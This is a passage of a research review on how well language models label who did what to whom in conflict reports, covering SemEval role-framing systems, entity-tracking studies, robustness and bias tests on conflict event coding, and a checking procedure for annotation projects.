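The official ranking also does not show large differences in main-role accuracy. TartanTritons finished only five points behind the winner on exact match, but its system gave the wrong main role to more than a quarter of the mentions. For a researcher who needs to separate antagonists from innocents, the main-role score is therefore the better basis for choosing a system.

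### Asking for the main role first

Some teams split the task into two prompts. In the first, they ask the model whether the party is a protagonist, an antagonist or innocent. In the second, they include that answer and ask for the finer role. Each question is simpler, and they can offer fewer options in the second. For example, only four finer roles remain if the party is innocent.

The evidence on whether two prompts work better than one is mixed. In the development tests reported in *Fane at SemEval-2025 Task 10*, the best exact match score rose from 35 percent with one prompt to 44 percent with two. In tests by Mahmoud and colleagues, using two prompts lowered GPT-4o's micro-F1 on the finer roles from 0.38 to 0.32 and hardly changed its accuracy on the main roles.

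Mahmoud and colleagues offer two possible explanations for the fall. A mistake in the first step may carry over into the second, or the model may benefit from considering both levels together. Their results by language cast doubt on the first explanation:

| Language | Main roles, one prompt | Main roles, two prompts | Finer roles (micro-F1), one prompt | Finer roles (micro-F1), two prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
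| English | 83% | 80% | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Hindi | 63% | 64% | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Portuguese | 78% | 81% | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Russian | 76% | 74% | 0.47 | 0.44 |

In Portuguese, GPT-4o got slightly more main roles right with two prompts than with one, but its score on the finer roles fell by almost half. Mistakes in the first step can't explain that drop. The second prompt may have been the problem, since the model found only 26 percent of the correct labels, down from 66 percent.

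The table also makes the conflict look smaller. Fane's experiments covered only English, where Mahmoud and colleagues found almost no difference.

The two studies also differ in other ways. Fane's system gave each mention only one finer role and could choose only from those under the predicted main role. The score of 44 percent was the best of 16 combinations of text and prompt on a development set of 90 English mentions, so the rise from 35 to 44 percent amounts to about eight mentions. The refined system scored 35 percent on the larger test set, which suggests that some of the gain was luck.

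Tan, Cui and Tang, in *YNUzwt at SemEval-2025 Task 10*, also moved step by step from main roles to finer ones without training a model. Their system came seventeenth in English, with an exact match score of 20 percent. This poor result doesn't show that a single prompt would have worked better with the same model.

A project that uses a current model should try both methods on a sample of its own texts. Cost may also affect the choice, since in Mahmoud and colleagues' tests the two short prompts cost about $3 in total and the single longer one about $5.

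### Summaries centred on one party

Another method is to have a model summarise what an article says about one party and then assign the role from the summary. In Fane's development tests with a single basic prompt, GPT-4o got 95 percent of main roles right from summaries that preserved the article's slant, 93 percent from the full text and only 69 percent from neutral summaries. Neutral summaries remove much of the loaded language that shows how the article portrays the party.

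In the two-prompt tests, giving the model only the sentences that name the party worked best for the finer roles. Rajeev and Mamidi (2025), in *adithjrajeev at SemEval-2025 Task 10*, gave a BERT-based classifier summaries centred on the party and reached an exact match of 25 percent in English.

Rønningstad (2025), in *LTG at SemEval-2025 Task 10*, selected relevant passages instead of summarising. With these passages, XLM-R did as well as or better than fine-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, which suggests that choosing the right text can make up for a smaller model.

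These methods have a serious drawback when a party's role changes. If a party is an antagonist early in an article and innocent later, a summary combines both portrayals into one description, so the model will probably assign the same role to every mention. Collecting all the sentences that name the party has the same effect, unless the prompt also marks which mention needs a label.

In some tests, the model labels roles for the whole case rather than act by act. In *Narrative Media Framing in Political Discourse* (2025), a model receives a full article and assigns its main hero, villain and victim each to a category, such as governments or climate activists.

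### Who did what to whom in a sentence

To label an act, a model has to identify the agent and the target from a sentence. This is a more basic skill than the one needed to label a portrayed role.

In *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) investigated whether models learn to identify these roles merely by predicting words. They studied BERT, GPT-2, Llama 2 and Persimmon, none of which had additional training in answering questions. They compared the numbers that represent each sentence inside the model, rather than asking the models questions.

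The first experiment used 94 sentences, such as "The lawyer saved the author". The researchers compared each one with two variants:

- "The author was saved by the lawyer" has the same agent and target but a different structure.
- "The author saved the lawyer" has the same structure but reverses the roles.

In all four models, the sentence with reversed roles was closer to the original, but people judged the opposite. The models' representations therefore reflected syntax more than who did what to whom.

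The information could still be present in a small part of the model. In a second experiment, Denning and colleagues used 1,200 sentences with more varied structures and trained a simple classifier to detect whether two sentences had the same roles or reversed roles. When the classifier used the main representations, its accuracy was mostly below 60 percent, where chance is 50 percent.

The classifier did better with some of BERT's attention heads, the components that control how strongly words in a sentence influence each other's representations. It was right 79 percent of the time with the best head, which linked the verb more strongly to the agent than to the target across most sentence structures, including passive ones. For comparison, about 70 percent of the human participants rated pairs with the same roles as more similar. The researchers examined attention heads only in BERT because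 their method required a model that can link words to later words as well as earlier ones.

These findings are a better guide to software that groups sentences by the similarity of their representations than to current chatbots. Such software might group "A punched B" with "B punched A", which would make it miss reversals. The findings don't mean that a current chatbot would confuse the lawyer with the author, because Denning and colleagues excluded models trained on human feedback, and a model can answer a question correctly even if roles have little effect on its overall representation of a sentence.

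A later study supports the view that word prediction teaches models part of the skill. Griffiths and Musolesi (2026), in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, trained four very small models on Wikipedia articles and then tested them with questions such as "Who took a walk?" To isolate what the models had learned from Wikipedia, they froze the main layers and trained only the parts that handle the input words and select the answer. The frozen models reached an F1 of 36 to 45 percent, compared with 24 to 26 percent for models with random settings. Full training on the questions raised F1 to between 45 and 66 percent. The largest model had only 57 million parameters outside its vocabulary, so these scores are a poor guide to how well current models would do.

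### Agents and targets across a document

Event argument extraction means finding the parties to each event, along with details such as its time and place. A news report may name the attacker in one paragraph and the target in another. *ANCHOR* (2026), which presents a system for extracting who did what, when, where, why and how, reviews recent work on the task.

In a re-evaluation of 14 methods on 16 datasets, language models given only a prompt and a few examples did far worse than much smaller models fine-tuned on annotated data. Newer methods add steps without training the model. In one, the model goes through a long document in pieces, collects possible parties and then discards the irrelevant ones. In another, it reasons about the event before choosing from a list of candidates. According to *ANCHOR*, these methods have narrowed the gap, and some match or beat fine-tuned models on certain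 benchmarks.

This is closer to act-by-act labelling than entity framing is, because each event has its own agent and target. But scores for individual events don't measure whether the events are in the right order, or whether a model has merged two mentions of the same blow.

### Keeping track of changes

Following roles through a conflict also requires a model to track how each act changes the situation. Researchers have tested a similar skill with objects that move from place to place.

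Drożdż and Heilbron (2026), in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, wrote short stories in which characters move objects around, then asked people and language models where one object ended up. When people had to name the place themselves, their accuracy fell from 87 percent for the simplest stories to 65 percent for the hardest ones they received. Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, two models with about 70 billion parameters, were almost perfect at every level of difficulty.

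The human scores come from people who had 40 seconds to read each story, whereas an annotator can reread a report as often as needed. The questions also covered only the object's final location, so a model could answer correctly without knowing where the object had been in between. Unlike an object, which is in one place at a time, a person in a fight can be B's target and C's attacker at the same moment.

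A model can answer correctly about the final state without keeping a running record. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examined models completing sentences about boxes whose contents change. When the researchers tried to read the location of every mentioned object from inside the model CodeLlama, they succeeded less than 30 percent of the time. But almost 90 percent of the time, they could tell whether an object was in the box that the question was about. The models apparently gathered the relevant information only once it was clear which box mattered.

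Tang and colleagues also found that the models handled removals in a fragile way, marking a removed object as something not to mention at all instead of removing it from one particular box. If models treated people in the same way, then after reading that A had stopped attacking B, they might overlook A's continuing attack on C. This is only a possibility, but it would be easy to test. The models in the study answered immediately, but earlier research indicates that writing out intermediate steps helps with this kind of task.

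*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) introduces StateBench, which tests models on sequences of up to about 64,000 changes. Leading Gemini, Claude and GPT models did well when each change replaced an old value with a new one, as when x changes from 4 to 2. They did much worse on long sequences when the new value depended on the old one, as when x increases by 5 or two variables swap values. On the hardest problems, their accuracy fell almost to zero.

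Conflict reports can contain both kinds of change. "B punched A" gives the new agent and target regardless of what happened before, but "Then the tables turned" makes sense only to a reader who knows who was attacking whom. Counting reversals depends on earlier values too, because each reversal adds to the previous total. A model should therefore name the agent and target of every act, and ordinary software can count the reversals. Most fights are very short by StateBench's standards (the long Amsterdam fight had 220 acts), so current models may cope well with them, but StateBench's numbers and variables are much less ambiguous than accounts of a brawl.

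### Scoring a sequence of roles

The timeline tool from Muratov and colleagues assigns finer roles using the 150 characters before and after each mention, so it can give the same party different roles in different mentions. The full system reached a micro-F1 of 0.51, counting only mentions that both the system and the annotators had marked. The score therefore doesn't fall if the tool misses the one paragraph in which an antagonist becomes a victim.

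SemEval's exact match ratio also scores each mention separately, so a system can score well while missing changes in a party's role. Suppose an article mentions a party ten times, presenting it as innocent in the fifth and sixth mentions and as an antagonist in the rest. A system that answers "antagonist" every time is right for 80 percent of the mentions but misses both changes.

Errors also add up. If they are independent, a system that gets 89.4 percent of main roles right will label two successive mentions correctly about 80 percent of the time and five in a row 57 percent of the time.

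The same problem arises with acts. If a model gets only the direction of A's punch wrong in the invented fight, it labels four of the five harmful acts between A and B correctly, but the record shows one act by A followed by four by B. Two of the three reversals are lost, and it looks as if A insulted B and B then beat A up.

A test of role sequences should therefore also report at least the share of real reversals that the model finds and the share of its reported reversals that are real. The test needs to include one-sided attacks as well as exchanges of blows, because otherwise a model that assumes every target hits back could get a high score.

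## Whether a model's role labels follow the acts or the wording

A model can label most acts correctly without relying on what happened. If it has learned that police officers restrain people and gang members attack them, it will often be right, but it will mislabel a gang member who restrains a violent officer. To detect this, researchers keep the events the same, change other details and count how many labels change.

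| What changes | Example | What the labels should do |
|---|---|---|
| Names | "B shoved A" becomes "A shoved B" | Agent and target swap |
| Loaded words | "B shoved A" becomes "B brutally shoved A" | Agent and target stay the same |
| Codebook layout | The entry for "intervention" moves from first to last | All labels stay the same |

The flip rate is the share of labels that change. It means little on its own, because a model may change its answer after any edit, or even when it reads the same text twice. Researchers therefore compare it with the flip rate after harmless edits, such as replacing "Monday" with "Tuesday".

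### Battles that became attacks on civilians

Muki and Owolabi (2026), in *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?*, ran such tests on ACLED's descriptions of 1,000 events in Nigeria and 1,000 in Cameroon. They compared four general models of 3 to 7 billion parameters with two models they had fine-tuned on 81,104 African events. Each model had to choose one of ACLED's six event types.

They measured two kinds of error:

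false illegitimation rate = battles labelled as violence against civilians / all battles

false legitimation rate = violence against civilians labelled as battles / all violence against civilians

Subtracting the false legitimation rate from the false illegitimation rate gives the "legitimization bias difference". A positive result means that the model is more likely to turn a battle into an attack on civilians than the reverse. These are the results for Cameroon:

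| Model | Battles labelled as violence against civilians | Violence against civilians labelled as battles |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 18.3% (62 of 339) | 0% (0 of 362) |
| Llama | 10.3% | 0% |
| Mistral | 4.7% | 1.7% |
| OLMo | 4.1% | 1.7% |
| AfroConfliBERT (fine-tuned) | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| AfroConfliLLAMA (fine-tuned) | 0.3% | 0.8% |

Gemma's errors in Nigeria were in the same direction. It mislabelled 62 battles (11.3 percent) as one-sided attacks and made no opposite errors. "Legitimation" is a strong word for this, since ACLED's battles include fights that one side had no right to start. But the errors do change the parties' roles, because ACLED names no attacker in a battle between armed groups, while a one-sided attack has one.

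Adding worked examples to the prompt didn't reliably remove the bias. In Cameroon, Gemma's bias difference fell from 18.3 percentage points to 4.0 with three examples per category, then rose to 8.1 with five. OLMo's rose from 1.6 points with three examples to 10.4 with five.

### Adding loaded words

Muki and Owolabi also inserted phrases that condemn one party. The highest flip rate, 66.7 percent, came from adding "violating human rights" to descriptions of events in Cameroon. But this test had only six labels across all the models, and four of them changed, so the true rate could be anywhere from 22 to 96 percent.

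The evidence that the word "unprovoked" affects the model's labels is stronger for Nigeria than for Cameroon. In Nigeria, the word changed 21.1 percent of 114 labels, compared with 4.4 percent for harmless edits. In Cameroon, it changed 16.7 percent, but harmless edits changed 12.2 percent, so the difference could be due to chance.

The models differed a lot in how they reacted to condemning phrases:

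| Model | Labels changed, Cameroon | Labels changed, Nigeria |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo | 37.5% | 34.2% |
| Mistral | 32.5% | 26.3% |
| Llama | 17.5% | 23.7% |
| Gemma | 10.0% | 18.4% |
| AfroConfliLLAMA (fine-tuned) | 5.0% | 10.5% |
| AfroConfliBERT (fine-tuned) | 0% | 7.9% |

The fine-tuned models' labels changed much less often, though some still did. Each percentage comes from about 40 labels. Only OLMo's and Mistral's labels for Nigeria changed clearly more often than they did after harmless edits.

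A changed label isn't always a mistake. "Unprovoked" is a claim about what happened earlier, and a reader could reasonably infer from it that the target wasn't fighting. "Brutally" gives no such information, so it is better for testing whether a model correctly identifies who acted against whom.

A model's explanation is a poor guide to whether a loaded word influenced its label. When Llama's label changed in Cameroon, its stated reason also changed 98 percent of the time, but the inserted word appeared in that reason in only 18 percent of cases. For Mistral, the figure was 8 percent.

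### Armies and rebels

The fine-tuned models still appeared to treat state forces differently from other armed groups. Muki and Owolabi measured this with the statistical parity difference:

share of state events labelled as violence against civilians − share of non-state events labelled as violence against civilians

Their appendix defines the measure for battles, but they apply it in their results to violence against civilians. For AfroConfliBERT in Nigeria, the difference was −31 percentage points, which they interpret as a bias in favour of the state.

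However, the measure compares different events, and the army may have attacked civilians in a smaller share of its events. AfroConfliBERT's overall accuracy in Nigeria was 97.2 percent, so it made 28 errors in 1,000 events. Half of those events involved state forces. Even if every error widened the gap, the errors could account for less than 6 of the 31 points, and the rest were already in ACLED's own labels.

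A fairer comparison uses only events that ACLED classed as violence against civilians. In Nigeria, Mistral was 22.5 points less likely to recognise such an event when state forces were responsible. The gap was 6.6 points for AfroConfliLLAMA and 4.0 for AfroConfliBERT, though the AfroConfliBERT gap could be due to chance. Fine-tuning therefore left some difference between types of actor, but it was probably much smaller than 31 points.

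The most direct test is to change the actor and keep the rest of the description the same. When Muki and Owolabi did this, labels did not change significantly more often than after harmless edits. But many of their substitutions were near-synonyms, such as "security forces" for "military", so their experiment didn't test what happens when the attacker and the target trade places.

### Rearranging the codebook

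He and colleagues tested four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on PLOVER coding. Each text came with the source and target already marked, and the model had to choose one of 15 categories for the action. Fuller guidance helped:

| What the prompt contained | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Category names only | 0.457 |
| Names and short definitions | 0.574 |
| Names, definitions, examples and rules for difficult cases | 0.633 |

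The researchers then reversed only the order of the entries in the fullest codebook. On a subset of 312 examples, 21.2 percent of the predictions changed, but accuracy only went from 61.9 to 62.5 percent because about as many labels became right as became wrong. Checking only accuracy would not reveal that about a fifth of the labels depended on the order of the codebook. In a study of escalation, that order could cause a threat to be labelled as an assault.

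An older system that applies PLOVER's rules through a fixed decision tree scored 0.824. Rules with a clear order may therefore work better in software than in a prompt.

He and colleagues also changed the category names. In one test, they replaced the names with neutral ones such as "LABEL_1". In another, they gave each definition the name of a different category, so the definition of a protest was named MOBILIZE. A model that followed the definitions would then label a protest MOBILIZE. The models rarely did this, and their F1 scores with swapped names were between 0.06 and 0.19.

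The prompts still used the old names outside the definitions. The general instructions, for example, still told the model to label "protest to request" as PROTEST. A model that gave the old answer might have been following that instruction, or it might have ignored the definitions and relied on what it had learned about words like "protest" in training. The test can't distinguish between these explanations.

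None of these tests shows whether a model can work out who acted against whom, because the prompt already contained that information. He and colleagues suggest reversing the source and target in future work.

### Tests on larger models

Larger models have some of the same weaknesses. Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, also reassigned definitions to different category names. When Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, labelled 200 reports of political violence in Pakistan, it followed the new definition in 24.5 percent of cases, gave the original label in 45 percent, and matched neither in the rest. This test also can't establish why a model chose the original label.

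Fine-tuning two smaller models made them give the original label more often, by 5 to 29 percentage points. If a project revises its definition of "victim", a model fine-tuned on the old labels may therefore keep using the old definition. Changing the examples in the prompt worked better. When Mishra and colleagues relabelled the examples to match the new definitions, Llama's F1 against those definitions rose from 0.39 to 0.79 on the Pakistani reports.

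A model's stated confidence is a poor warning that an unsuitable definition has changed its labels. Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, asked nine models, including the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3, to identify toxic comments. Giving the models a definition meant for a different task changed their labels but did not lower their stated confidence. Better prompts corrected only 34.8 percent of the errors the models had made when given just the name of the task.

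In *Poli-Bias*, Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) did swap attackers and targets. They wrote 61 scenarios in which one country commits a violation of international law against another, then exchanged the countries' names. Seven models of up to 397 billion parameters classified the act, rated its severity and argued each country's case. Another model scored each pair of answers from 0 (equal treatment) to 15.

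All seven models treated countries in conflict or political tension less equally than invented countries or pairs such as France and Germany. The average gap ranged from 0.5 points for Gemma 4 to 2.1 for the 122-billion-parameter Qwen3.5. Rewording the opening sentence without swapping the countries also produced differences, but swapping the countries added to them. In both model families with two sizes, the larger model was more even-handed.

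In 22.3 percent of the pairs involving conflict or tension, Qwen3.5-122B also rejected the scenario as false for only one of the two countries. In an annotation project, this could be worse than a biased label, because if a model does not record one side's attacks, the record will contain only the other side's.

These scores reflect legal analysis and argument, so they don't show how often a model would name the wrong agent. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* is closer to the problem of reaching a verdict. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) asked GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B who was at fault in 2,939 stories from "Am I the Asshole".

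| Change | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Small edits, such as a different time of day | 7.5% |
| Retelling the story from another point of view or without the forum's language | 24.3% |
| Asking for the explanation before the verdict | 22.8% |
| Moving the instructions to a different part of the prompt | 22.5% |

The small edits made little difference compared with the models' own inconsistency, since the models gave differing verdicts in 4 to 13 percent of cases when they judged the same story three times. The other edits had a larger effect. Verdicts that everyone was at fault changed in about half of the edited versions, compared with 9 percent for verdicts that blamed only the other party. This instability is a serious weakness for judging escalating conflicts. Models designed to reason at length still changed 19.4 percent of their verdicts in a smaller test.

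Newer models have replaced all four of these, and none of the studies covers the leading closed models of late 2026. A project should run the tests on the model it intends to use.

### Assistants or replacements

A model with these weaknesses can still save annotators time. *Large Language Models Are Effective Human Annotation Assistants* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this with experts who work on the Global Terrorism Database. The experts first group news reports by event, then record details such as the country and the number of people killed.

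The models did poorly at sorting reports on their own. The best method, which used GPT-4o-mini, reproduced 203 of the experts' 371 sets. But when the experts recorded nine details for 212 events, the model's suggestions cut their time by 25 percent. They used about 60 percent of the suggestions overall, and 92 percent of those for the country.

Most of the models Gu and colleagues tested also gave made-up answers. When a report didn't contain a detail, they identified it as missing only about a quarter of the time. A model that does this would name an attacker when given a report that two groups "clashed".

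Experts who see the model's suggestions may also accept them too easily. They agreed with each other more when they had the suggestions, which could mean that the suggestions helped or that they copied the same mistakes. But experts who had not seen the suggestions still agreed with the model over 55 percent of the time, so copying probably doesn't explain most of the 60 percent.

### A procedure for checking a model

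A project can combine these tests before it lets a model label a large collection of conflicts, and most of the tests require only a sample of the collection.

1. Have two people independently label a sample that includes one-sided attacks, exchanges of blows and reports that don't say who struck first. With 400 acts, a 5 percent error rate would have a margin of about 2 percentage points. The real margin is wider because acts from the same fight tend to share errors. Set part of the sample aside for a final test.

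2. Run the model twice on the same texts, then again after harmless edits. The flip rates from these runs are the baseline for the other tests.

3. Swap the parties' names and check that the agents and targets swap too. Run a version with invented names as well, and count refusals separately for each side. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) adds two useful controls. Its scenarios vary which country comes first in the text, and models answer opposite questions about who acted more and less justifiably. A project can likewise ask for the agent and the target in separate prompts. If the model gives the same name both times, at least one answer is wrong.

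4. Add loaded words such as "brutally". The direction of the act and the injuries should stay the same. Labels for blame may reasonably change if the new words add information, as "unprovoked" does.

5. Shuffle the codebook at least twice. If a label changes with the order, a person should decide it.

6. Show the model each act alone, with enough text to identify the people, and then show it the whole conflict. In the invented fight, A is the agent of the punch at 0:14 whether or not the model knows that B later kicks A. If the model changes its answer after reading about the kick, it may be treating B as the aggressor throughout. Labels such as "retaliation" need the full sequence, so they shouldn't be part of this comparison.

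When the model and the human labels disagree, the model isn't necessarily wrong. In *When F1 Is Not Enough*, Tai and Li (2026) recommend reading five to ten examples of each common error and deciding whether the model broke a clear rule, the codebook was unclear or the human label was doubtful. They revise the codebook only if the same defect appears in most of the examples, then test the revision on new texts. One of their cases shows that a written codebook can be unclear. The team that developed a codebook on how politicians claim credit reached an alpha of 0.78 after training together, while outsiders with only the written version reached about 0.43.

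In the last step, a person reviews the reversals the model recorded. In the earlier example with 100 real reversals among 1,000 transitions, a model that gets 5 percent of directions wrong would record about 176 reversals, nearly half of them false. Checking those 176 would remove the false ones and take less than a fifth of the work of checking every transition.

It would not find the 10 or so real reversals that the model missed among the other 824. Reviewers should therefore also check a random sample of the 824, as well as any transition whose direction changed during the tests. They should label the acts before they see the model's answer, so that they don't simply approve it.

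Reviewers who don't have time for all 176 can start with the disputed reversals, but they should still sample the undisputed ones, because a model can make the same mistake in every run. How much review is needed also depends on the material. Muki and Owolabi estimate that people would have to check about 47 percent of the Cameroonian events to bring the accuracy of the general models' remaining labels above 80 percent.
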